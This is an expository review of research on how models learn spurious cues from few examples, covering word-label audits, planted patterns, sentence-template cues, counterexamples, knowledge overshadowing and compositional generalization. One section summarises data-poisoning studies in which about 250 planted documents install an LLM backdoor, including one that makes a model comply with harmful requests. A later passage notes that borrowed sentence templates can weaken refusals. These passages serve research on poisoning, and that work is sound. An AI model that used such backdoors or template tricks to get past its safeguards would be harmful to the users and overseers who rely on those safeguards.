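Earlier audits often ranked words by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of p̂ divided by the label's overall share. This measure ignores how often a word occurs, so words seen only once rank highest. To avoid this, researchers set arbitrary minimum counts, and audits that use the z-statistic may do the same. *CKBP v2* (2023), a benchmark for commonsense knowledge, reports 83 suspicious words out of 3,852, after leaving out words that occurred fewer than 20 times. Such minimum counts exclude rare words, but *Towards Operationalizing Right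 to Data Protection* (2024) treats rare words strongly linked to one label, such as a film director's name in reviews, as spurious cues with a large effect on models.

The z-test is better suited to detecting bias in how people create data. Gardner and colleagues model this bias as a person discarding an example with probability *r* when a certain word appears with the "wrong" label. If the labels would otherwise be balanced, the word's share of the favoured label becomes 1/(2 − *r*). Discarding about 18% of the word's "wrong"-label examples raises that share from 50% to 55%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 55% but increases z, so this kind of cue is easy to detect in a large dataset.

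Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models pick up such biases. They took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label an average probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. For a model trained on a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was only about 2 points. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and they tested only words that occurred at least 20 times, so their results do not show whether a model would use a phrase it had seen five times.

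### Why training does not correct a rare cue

A simple classifier shows why a few examples can be enough. Suppose it scores a review by adding up the weights of the phrases in it. After each training example, the algorithm adjusts the weights of the phrases in that example in proportion to the classifier's error and leaves all other weights unchanged.

A common word such as "the" appears in both positive and negative reviews, so the training adjustments for it mostly cancel out. A phrase that occurs only in five positive reviews receives five adjustments in the same direction, and even in a dataset of a million reviews, the other reviews don't reverse them.

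The size of each adjustment depends on how strongly the feature appears in the input, such as how bright a pattern is in an image. If the feature has strength *s*, the error is *e* and the step size is η, one example changes the weight by η*es*. This changes the score of the next input with the same feature at the same strength by η*es*². Doubling the strength therefore quadruples the effect of a single example on the score, if the error stays the same.

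A phrase can fail to become a cue when the rest of the review already makes the verdict obvious, because the classifier then makes almost no error and the phrase's weight hardly changes. Unlike this classifier, a neural network uses many of the same weights to process different phrases. Examples without the phrase can therefore indirectly change how the network treats it, but they still do not show what should happen when it appears.

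### How many examples a planted cue needs

To find out how many examples are enough for a model to learn a cue, researchers plant the cue in the training data and vary how often it appears. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) did this in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, using three image datasets with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small shape in one corner or faint noise across the image, to a few images of one class. They kept the labels correct, so a handwritten zero with the pattern was still labeled a zero.

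After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of the chosen class by more than 10 percentage points. For the strongest noise pattern, three planted images were enough to raise the count significantly on all three datasets, for both classes tested on each. In some cases one was enough. Patterns spread over the whole picture generally had more effect than small ones. Networks with more parameters did not always learn the link more easily.

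An ordinary test would have missed the problem, because accuracy on unaltered test images of handwritten digits stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% however many training images carried a pattern. When the researchers added the pattern to test images of the other classes, accuracy began to fall further once around 10 to 100 training images carried it. Penalising large weights or adding random noise to the images reduced the effect but did not remove it.

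*Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) also reports that networks can learn a feature from a single training image. But this did not happen for every feature tested, and the paper suggests that randomness in training may explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues also tried natural backgrounds, because artificial patterns are unusually distinct. They removed every training image with a certain context, such as autumn, from a dataset of photographs, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. If the only autumn pictures show aeroplanes, all other combinations of autumn and an object are missing, and the network may learn to call a bear in an autumn forest an aeroplane. Putting back ten such images had a significant effect in five of nine trials. This setup is closer to how a cue would arise by accident, but the effect was less reliable than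 with the strongest artificial pattern.

A cue can be as small as one token. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains only small added matrices. They inserted a single date at a random position in the training texts of one class, then tested the model on 25,000 texts that all contained the date.

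| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No date inserted | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date inserted in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date inserted in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The date determined about 98% of the predictions, even though it took up little of each text. But the experiment doesn't show how few examples a model needs to learn such a cue, because the date appeared in every training text of its class. When Mateos Salles and colleagues put the date in only a quarter or half of the texts, models still came to rely on it, and they relied on it more when the added matrices were larger.

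Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many examples a model needs to learn a cue during pretraining. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a fixed phrase preceded meaningless text. Security researchers call a model's hidden response to a chosen phrase a backdoor. The team trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more data, up to 260 billion tokens, as is usual in practice.

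With 100 documents, the models did not learn the response, but with 250 they learned it at every size. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, which made little difference. The number of planted documents therefore predicted whether a model learned the response much better than their share of the data did.

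They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where a phrase made a model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Increasing the ordinary training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many planted examples the model needed to learn the cue. The models generally still behaved normally when the prompt contained a similar phrase instead, so they had learned a fairly specific cue.

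### Does the number of examples matter, or their share?

In the simple classifier, adding ordinary documents does not directly weaken the link, because they do not contain the planted phrase. This is one reason the number of planted documents might matter more than their share of the data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses this mathematically for a network with a single artificial neuron. If the neuron cannot learn new features, the strength a planted cue needs is proportional to π^(−1/2), where π is the planted share of the data. If it can, the neuron becomes a detector for the cue, and the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4).

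The planted share fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models in Souly and colleagues' experiment. According to these formulas, the cue would then have to be 4.7 times as strong without feature learning but only 2.2 times as strong with it. This helps to explain why dilution has so little effect, but the required strength still rises, so the formulas do not predict a constant number of planted documents. The proof also covers only simple artificial data, and a phrase in a text has no obvious equivalent of cue strength.

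Other experiments have found that a text's share of the corpus does matter. *Hubble* (2025) trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, including inserted texts such as biographies and book passages. The models memorised a text better when it made up a larger share of the corpus, so a password that appeared once was more likely to be memorised in a small corpus than in a large one. The two findings may differ because reciting a password requires the exact string, while Souly and colleagues' models only had to connect a phrase, repeated hundreds of times, with one general kind of output. The *Hubble* models could also forget a text that stopped appearing during training, whereas Souly and colleagues spread their documents over the whole of pretraining.

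The share also matters when other examples pair the same cue with a different response. Murray and colleagues studied the chat model Tülu 3, which tends to write "I hope it is correct" when it answers two-part mathematics problems. They traced this to a part of its fine-tuning data that contains the phrase, and trained models on different mixtures of these examples with and without it. Models never used the phrase if their fine-tuning data lacked it. Otherwise, how often they used it depended on the mixture. The cue here was the form of the question, and the examples without the phrase were counterexamples.

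Later training can weaken a planted cue even without counterexamples. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on ordinary text, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German gradually became less reliable. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides some evidence, using a planted preference for one name over another. After supervised fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. These models are all smaller than today's chat models, so the trend may not continue at that scale.

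### Why accidental cues are harder to learn

A planted cue is easier for a model to learn than a phrase that happens to accompany one response, because the researcher can choose a phrase that occurs nowhere else and make the same response follow it every time. An accidental phrase usually consists of ordinary words that also appear in many other examples with other responses.

In many of these experiments, the planted phrase is also the only clue to the response. Nothing else in an ordinary English document would lead a model to expect meaningless text or German, so the model makes a large error and has much to learn from the phrase. When a positive review contains an unusual phrase, the other words are usually enough to predict the label, so the error is small. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues' planted images had correct labels and the networks still learned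 the pattern.

Researchers can also choose how strong to make a planted feature, but a stronger feature is not always more effective. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a mathematical study of simple classifiers, points out that a very strong feature makes the planted examples easy to classify, which may reduce their influence on the rest of training. In terms of the simple classifier, *s* rises but *e* falls.

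The planting experiments therefore show that a model can learn a cue from few examples, but they don't show how many of the 6,250 accidental phrases it would use. The image networks may also have had more chances to learn from each example. In the test with natural backgrounds, the network saw each picture 20 times during training, so it saw ten autumn pictures a total of 200 times.

In pretraining, chance alone rarely gives a phrase the same label more than about 20 times in a row, but even 100 consistent documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The probability that 250 occurrences agree by chance is 2^(−249), effectively zero. An accidental cue with that many consistent examples must have a common cause, such as a template or a data source that pairs a phrase with one kind of response. Post-training data can contain such pairings, as in the refusals tied to "iPhone 13"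 that Murray and colleagues describe.

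## What happens when a task is seen with only some topics?

A sentence pattern can become a cue in the same way as a phrase. If the training data use one pattern for facts about countries and another for facts about books, a model may learn to infer a prompt's topic from its pattern. It can then make mistakes when a prompt about a country follows the pattern for books. Shaib and colleagues tested this with training data in which each pattern occurred with only one topic.

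### One sentence pattern for each topic

A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and "When was Rome founded?" both consist of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and another verb. A template can therefore recur thousands of times even if the words that fill it are rare.

Shaib and colleagues took their facts from T-REx, a dataset based on Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object, such as Paris to France, through a relation such as country, occupation or author. The task was always to name the object, and the relation served as the topic. The researchers gave each relation its own template, worded vaguely so that it would not reveal the relation. The training set had 21,606 examples from 17 relations. Because each relation had only one template, the set covered only 17 of the 289 possible pairings of template and relation, leaving most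 pairings missing, as in the smaller grid with recipes and contracts.

They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open language models, and tested them with five variants of each prompt. Each model had to complete the sentence, in this example with "France".

| Variant | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with |
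| Synonym | The words, but not the meaning or template | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to |
| Antonym | The words and the meaning, but not the template | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with |
| Disfluent | Random words replace the originals, but the template stays | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under |
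| Paraphrase | The template, but not the meaning | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and |

The researchers also put each subject into the templates of other relations. For example, they put Paris into the template for literary or musical genres and still counted only "France" as right. The next table shows the instruction-tuned models' share of right answers, first with the relation's own template and then with another relation's.

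| Parameters | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The largest model's score on exact prompts fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when the template came from another relation, and the smaller models did not lose more. Versions without instruction tuning showed the same pattern. With the relation's own template, scores were about as high with antonyms as with synonyms, which Shaib and colleagues take as evidence that the template can override a prompt's meaning.

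Some of the wrong answers matched the borrowed template. When a prompt about Catalonia used the template for "instance of", a relation that states what kind of thing something is, the model answered "province" instead of "Spain". For Tarn-et-Garonne, a French department named after two rivers, it answered "river". The model had apparently learned to use the template as a cue for the relation.

This was less clearly a mistake. The prompt specified only that Catalonia had a fundamental association with something, and during training only the wording distinguished one relation from another for the same subject. A person who had learned from the same examples might also answer "province". The experiment therefore shows that models learn a link between wording and topic, but it doesn't show that they follow this link when the wording clearly means something else.

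### Was the cue really the grammar?

The paper's main example is "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question that follows the template of "Where is Paris located?" and still gets the answer "France". But with the relation's own template, nonsense prompts scored only 0.13 to 0.24, although they had the same sequence of parts of speech as the prompts that scored above 0.9. Paraphrases, which break that sequence, scored much higher than nonsense at every model size. These scores do not support, as a general result, Zewe's report in MIT News that models often gave the right answer even when the question was complete nonsense.

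Shaib and colleagues' criteria support the same conclusion. They expect a model that relies on templates to score well on both antonym and disfluent prompts within a topic, but in this experiment only the antonym scores were high.

The models may have used the position of small grammatical words as the cue. In the examples above, the exact and antonym prompts have "is", "to", "a" and "with" in the same positions, while the nonsense prompt keeps only "to". Such a frame of common words is closer to an n-gram with gaps than to an abstract grammatical pattern. The study did not vary the common words and the grammatical pattern separately.

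The antonym prompts are also a weak test of whether a model ignores meaning. To "lack a superficial detachment" means, if anything, to be attached, so "France" is still a sensible completion. Other antonym prompts do reverse the meaning, such as one in which the subject "rarely connects to" the object, but a model trained only to complete pairs has no better answer for those either.

The 13-billion-parameter model's performance dropped less on antonyms than on synonyms when the template changed. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the model may rely more on syntax when the meaning is unclear. But relying more on the template should make performance drop more when the template changes, so this result seems to contradict their explanation.

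### Tests on models that were already trained

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in models they had not trained. They used parts of FlanV2, a collection of training examples built by inserting each input into one of several fixed prompt wordings. In one part, the task is to identify the sentiment of tweets, and in another, e-SNLI, it is natural language inference. The table shows the scores on synonym prompts, first for pairings of input and wording that the researchers classed as "in-domain", then for "cross-domain" ones.

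| Model | Tweet sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

These drops look like those in the first experiment, but "cross-domain" has a different meaning here. The researchers gave the model each input with every exact wording, then classed the pairings it got right as in-domain and those it got wrong as cross-domain, rather than using the actual pairings in the training data. A synonym prompt differs only slightly from an exact one, so a model that fails with the exact wording will tend to fail with the synonym too.

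Selection alone can produce a drop. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right with a clear wording and 50% with a confusing one, whatever the topic, and that each synonym version is as clear or confusing as the original. If half the prompts use each wording, the pairings the model first got right will score about 76% on synonyms, and those it first got wrong about 57%. The procedure would show a drop of 19 percentage points even though the model had learned no link between wording and topic. Most of the drops on tweets are larger than this, so selection may not explain all of them, but the size of the remaining effect is unknown.

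Other scores are hard to interpret. GPT-4o scored 0.89 on in-domain nonsense versions of the inference prompts but only 0.44 on the synonym versions, and reliance on templates does not obviously explain the gap. Some antonym prompts asked what the attitude of a tweet was *not*, but the expected answer was still the tweet's actual sentiment. GPT-4o-mini's answer of "neutral" for a tweet labelled positive was therefore correct for the question asked. Llama-4-Maverick's four in-domain scores on tweets are all multiples of one sixth, and its cross-domain scores are multiples of one ninth, which suggests they rest on very few cases.

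Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama's steady inference scores as a sign that it had memorised the input-answer pairs. They describe their results for GPT-4o and Llama as speculative, because they could confirm training on FlanV2 only for OLMo-2-7B. On tweets, OLMo-2-7B's score for in-domain nonsense prompts was again low, at 0.15. They also report that combining a harmful request with a sentence pattern from an unrelated topic can make some models less likely to refuse it.

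Such a cue can also make errors harder to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) linked question templates to an attribute, such as a person's profession, in synthetic fine-tuning data. Without the link, a detector that flags answers the model gives a low probability was almost perfect at finding false ones. As the link grew stronger, this detector failed badly and most other detectors got worse, probably because a model following a well-learned cue gives its false answers a high probability.

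### What a few counterexamples can do

In Shaib and colleagues' training data, 272 of the 289 pairings were missing. Natural datasets usually contain at least a few examples of an unusual combination, and these can have a large effect. The main evidence for this comes from now-outdated models. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, examined why pretrained models did better than untrained ones on HANS, the test set for word-overlap shortcuts in inference.

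Tu and colleagues found that the models learned from a small minority of the fine-tuning examples. This contradicted the explanation that pretraining had taught the models enough about language to handle sentence types missing from the fine-tuning data. In MNLI, they counted 727 examples in which the hypothesis used only words from the premise but did not follow from it, which is more than the 261 McCoy and colleagues had counted but still less than 0.2% of the data.

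To test the effect of such examples, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed examples from the training data, starting with those with the highest word overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of examples at random left the scores unchanged. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, the models had probably also learned from sentences with high but incomplete overlap.

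Pretraining still mattered, because it helped the models learn from the few counterexamples. With the full data, BERT-base scored 62.5% on HANS and BERT-large scored 71.4%. RoBERTa-large, which was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. A BERT model trained from scratch on the same inference data scored 49.9%.

The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard they are. Tu and colleagues also studied a dataset where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Pairs with identical words usually do, but 247 of the dataset's 364,000 pairs were exceptions. These exceptions did not help much, and even the best pretrained model scored only 42.6% on a challenge set of such pairs. In one pair, the first question is whether all dogs are smart or some can be dumb, and the second is whether all dogs are dumb or some can be smart.

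The researchers then trained models directly on up to 11,990 examples from each challenge set. The models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on the question pairs. HANS's template sentences average 9.2 words, while the questions average 20.7 and have more complex grammar.

Models also need more time to learn from rare examples. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI items levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who ends training when MNLI accuracy levels off may therefore do so before the model has learned the exceptions.

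### Cues that a model still needs

Counterexamples are especially important for cues that a model cannot simply ignore. Word overlap is one of these, because replacing one of the shared words in an entailed hypothesis often changes the answer. Joshi and colleagues measure this with two probabilities:

- **Probability of necessity (PN):** among examples that have the feature and the label, how likely the label is to change if the feature changes.
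- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** among examples that have neither, how likely adding the feature is to produce the label.

They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. An irrelevant feature, such as a date stamp on a review, has a low PS and a low probability of necessity (PN), while "not" has a high PN for contradiction but a low PS. The topic of a prompt is often like "not" in this respect. A model needs to recognise a contract to summarise it well, but the topic does not determine whether it should summarise the contract or translate it.

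Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when an irrelevant feature has no correlation with the label in the training data. The feature was two exclamation marks at the end of a hypothesis. They balanced the labels among examples with the marks and among those without, trained RoBERTa on one group, and tested it on the other. It did about equally well on both groups.

The same procedure failed for word overlap. A model trained on high-overlap examples with balanced labels did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially when the hypothesis followed from the premise. The two groups require different knowledge: a high-overlap example may require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same thing, while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels removes the correlation between the feature and the label, but it does not teach a model how the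 feature interacts with the rest of the input.

Erasing the feature from the model's internal activations did not work either. Removing the information about word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on high-overlap examples whose hypothesis does not follow, while removing the exclamation marks had little effect. A model needs information about word overlap to classify these examples correctly, just as it must detect "not" to interpret "not bad".

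These interactions also make challenge set results harder to interpret. RoBERTa correctly labelled 93.6% of the non-entailed items with high overlap in MNLI's own test data, but only 56.2% of those in HANS. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives and sentences with "probably". Joshi and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty with cues like overlap is learning their rare or unseen combinations with other features.

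### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

A rare combination can be present in the training data and still lose to a common one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this "knowledge overshadowing". A prompt contains two conditions, *A* and *B*, but the model answers almost as if *B* were missing:

p(*y* | *A*, *B*) ≈ p(*y* | *A*)

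For example, the researchers asked the 7-billion-parameter version of the first OLMo model for outstanding female AI scientists. Its answers included Fei-Fei Li, but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In the model's public training data, they counted 431 mentions that paired "male" with "AI scientist" and none that paired "female" with it.

To test the effect of such imbalances, they fine-tuned models on artificial facts. Each set contained a common type of example and a rarer one that shared most of its words but had a different answer. A simple case would be "Happy New", followed by "Year", and "Happy Groundhog", followed by "Day". A model that ignored "Groundhog" would write "Happy Groundhog Year". Zhang and colleagues measured

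*R* = HR / RR

where HR is the rate at which the model gives the common answer to the rarer prompt, and RR is the rate at which it gives that answer to the common prompt, where it belongs. When the common examples outnumbered the rarer ones by 10 to 1, *R* was 45.7% for Llama-2-7B on questions about the dates of events. At 100 to 1, it was 70.5%. The rate also rose with the imbalance on questions about places and a person's gender, and on questions with a negation.

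The errors came from combining part of one training example with the answer to another, even though every statement in the training data was true within the artificial setting.

In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch and fitted the rate to a simple formula:

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P* / *P*<sub>c</sub>)

*P* is the number of common examples divided by the number of rarer ones, and α and *P*<sub>c</sub> are constants. Each doubling of *P* therefore adds the same amount to the rate. The researchers fitted similar formulas for model size and for relative length, which is the combined length of the shared and distinctive words divided by the length of the distinctive words. One model answered the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". The researchers count one distinctive token in that prompt, "singer",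 and six shared ones, so its relative length is 7.

Formulas fitted to the models trained from scratch predicted the rates in fine-tuned models with an average relative error of 8%. But they cannot hold at every imbalance, because a line through the 2024 results for Llama-2-7B at 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 would pass 100% before the imbalance reached 10,000 to 1.

The effect of model size is also less certain than the formula implies. In the 2024 experiments on random token sequences, five Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters had average rates between 77% and 82%, and the rate increased little with size except in the largest model. Much of the apparent size effect came from comparing different model families, which also differ in their pretraining data.

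For larger models, the 2025 paper reports only individual cases. In one, GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the prompt was short, but 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead".

More recent results are evidence against a simple version of the idea, that models favour whatever is most famous. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists and measured each scientist's fame by the length, views and external links of their page. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, but in only 44.6–57.1% of those the models got wrong. Models therefore seem to have been slightly less likely to choose the wrong candidate when that candidate was more famous. This does not refute overshadowing, which concerns how often a particular pair of conditions occurs with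 an answer. Models may also know more about famous scientists, including which facts do not apply to them.

### Learning a combination that never appeared

Missing combinations do not always lead to errors. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the adjective comes before the number. They trained small language models from scratch on 100 million words of English, in which they found 2,448 sentences with this construction, about 0.02% of the total.

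In the test, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four altered versions: one with the adjective and number swapped, and three that each left out the article, the adjective or the number. Each phrase was scored by its probability, adjusted for how common its words were. A model had to get all four comparisons right, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

Models trained on the full text scored about 70%. After the researchers removed all 2,448 sentences, new models still scored 47%. Models that counted sequences of two or four words scored 0% even with the full text, so such short sequences could not explain the result. The researchers then replaced the construction with an ungrammatical order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on that text scored only 37% when tested on the ungrammatical order, although it appeared often in their training text.

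The models had apparently learned from related phrases. "A few days" also combines "a" with a plural noun, and "five miles is a long way" treats a plural measure as a single unit. Misra and Mahowald found that removing such phrases as well lowered the models' scores for the unseen construction more than removing a large amount of random text did. A more superficial pattern also helped. In the training text, adjectives followed "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers did, and the scores fell when the researchers made the two equally common. So a shallow cue can help a model with a new combination when it happens to favor the right answer.

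The researchers also divided the sentences with the construction into two halves of 1,224, one with more varied words than the other. Models trained on the more varied half generally gave higher scores to new examples, except when only the numbers varied.

These results concern a single construction, and the test measured only whether a model preferred the right form, not whether it understood the phrase. The training text also contained many phrases that shared parts of the missing one, which is like having several cells filled around an empty cell in the grid of tasks and topics. Shaib and colleagues' data had no such neighbouring examples, because each template occurred with only one relation.

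### How many combinations are enough?

No general threshold is known, but work since 2025 has identified conditions under which models can recombine what they have learned. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), the more combinations are missing from training, the less likely the network is to learn a solution that handles them, and this probability drops sharply. The analysis also predicts that when the network fails, it typically gives a new combination one of the outputs it learned in training.

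In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how much evidence a model needs to handle a particular new combination. Their simplest task has three input tokens and one output token. A hidden rule combines the first two tokens into an intermediate value, and a second rule combines that value with the third token to give the output.

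If the pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) have the same intermediate value, they give the same output with any third token. A model could infer that they share this value if it saw both pairs give the same output with the third token *e*. If it also knew the output for (*a*, *b*, *f*), it could work out the output for (*c*, *d*, *f*) without having seen it.

Chang and colleagues use *k* for the number of shared contexts, such as *e*, required to justify a substitution. An input is within "*k*-coverage" if a chain of these substitutions connects it to a training example. With 50 possible tokens, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test item made from familiar parts at *k* = 1. An ideal learner that needed only one shared context would therefore get all of them right.

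Coverage alone was not always enough for the neural networks. When trained on 10,000 examples, they learned items with many shared contexts much faster than items with few, and some items with few shared contexts remained difficult even after very long training. On items outside coverage, accuracy stayed at the 1 in 50 expected from guessing. Chang and colleagues suggest that the need for more shared contexts explains why models struggle with rare combinations in natural data, which may technically be covered but have too little evidence.

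The artificial tasks use random rules, so models can learn them only by substitution. Natural language gives models more to learn from, because words with similar meanings tend to behave similarly. This may be why Misra and Mahowald's models could learn a construction they had never seen, while models trained on the artificial tasks could not generalize beyond coverage.

In experiments with images, adding new combinations helped more than adding examples of old ones. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), image-recognition models that were perfect on familiar combinations lost 60–80% of their accuracy on unseen ones, even with four times as much training data of the same kind, but adding new combinations helped. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that image generators also benefited more from covering a larger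 share of the possible combinations than from adding images for each one.

When a prompt combines three or more features, the training data may not need to include every combination. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) describes a robot model trained on a quarter of 64 possible tasks, chosen to cover every pair of instruction parts. The model succeeded 78.2% of the time on tasks it had not seen, compared with 78.6% overall for a model trained on all 64. Models trained on small sets that included every individual part, but not every pair, performed poorly.

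This saving is possible because a few combinations can contain many pairs. Three instruction parts with four options each make 64 combinations, and 16 well-chosen ones contain every pair of options. But with only a task and a topic, each pair is a complete combination, so covering every pair requires filling the whole grid. The method would save data only if the prompts also varied in something else, such as language or format.

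Networks may also represent the parts of an input separately but fail to use them correctly in new combinations, according to earlier evidence cited in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026).

Success on a supposedly new combination also needs checking. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that many positive results for models that answer directly may come from the design of the benchmark. Different combinations can be equivalent, so a model may pass by repeating something it has already learned. The paper also notes that the training data of large pretrained models are largely unknown, so researchers often cannot tell whether a test combination was missing from the data.

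## If two cues fit the training data equally well, which one is learned?

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, can favour one of two cues even when both predict every training label correctly. A few lines of algebra show why, and nearly the same algebra describes some recent results from language models.

### Two cues and two weights

Suppose each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two numerical cues that always have the same sign as the label. The first cue has size *a* and the second has size 1, so every positive example is (*a*, 1) and every negative example is (−*a*, −1). The model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds the results to get a score, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. It converts this score into a probability that the label is positive:

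P(+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

Both weights start at zero. After each example, gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, adds η*ey*(*x*₁, *x*₂) to the weights, where η is the step size and *e* is the probability that the model gave to the wrong label. For positive and negative examples alike, *y*(*x*₁, *x*₂) equals (*a*, 1). Every step therefore moves the weights in the same direction, and after any number of steps they are

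(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *c*(*a*, 1)

where *c* is a positive number that grows during training.

Now suppose the cues conflict in a new example. The first indicates a positive label and the second a negative one, so the input is (*a*, −1), and the score is

*s* = *ca* × *a* − *c* × 1 = *c*(*a*² − 1)

With *a* = 2 and *c* = 1, the score is 3, and the model is about 95% confident in the label that the larger cue indicates. The training data contained no evidence for this choice. As in the simple phrase classifier, a cue's size counts twice, first in the weight and then in the score. Further training makes the model more confident, reaching 99.8% at *c* = 2. If the cues are the same size, the score is zero and the model gives each label 50%.

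This toy model receives its cues as numbers, but a language model has to compute a cue such as "the main verb ends in -ing" from many words. The toy model also keeps *a* fixed, but training can change how strongly a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, respond to a cue. Finally, the toy model's cues never disagree in training. If the data included a counterexample whose label followed the smaller cue, weights of the form *c*(*a*, 1) would misclassify it whenever *a* is greater than 1, and enough further training would change their ratio.

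The training algorithm also affects which cue is learned. Language models usually train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the toy model, this division cancels *a*, so both weights grow equally and the score in a conflict becomes *c*(*a* − 1). When gradient descent reaches 95% confidence in the larger cue when the cues conflict, its score on the training examples is 5. At the same training score, Adam would be about 84% confident. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a similar difference in small neural networks, where gradient descent learned a straight boundary between two classes and Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible boundary.

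### Simplicity bias

A model can also learn one cue over another because the other requires a more complicated rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a cue's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify examples as accurately as possible using that cue. If positive examples have high values and negative ones have low values, a single cut-off separates them. If the two labels alternate in five bands along the scale, the model needs four cut-offs.

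Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can end up learning only the simpler of two cues. Each input in their proof has *d* numbers: a simple cue that separates the labels with a single cut-off, a cue that separates them with three bands, and *d* − 2 numbers that are pure noise. Training uses a number of examples at least proportional to *d*² and adjusts only the first layer of weights, which start out very small. It minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for examples that the network already classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. With high probability, after a constant number of steps, the network classifies almost every new example correctly, and its weights on the simple cue are larger than those on the three-band cue by a factor of roughly √*d*. The weights on the three-band cue have barely moved from their starting values.

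One reason the model learns the simple cue instead of the three-band cue is that, in the three-band cue, one label occupies the middle band and the other occupies both ends. Examples at opposite ends push a weight in opposite directions, so their effects initially cancel. This doesn't happen with the simple cue. The model learns the simple cue even when that cue separates the labels by a much smaller distance than the three-band cue does.

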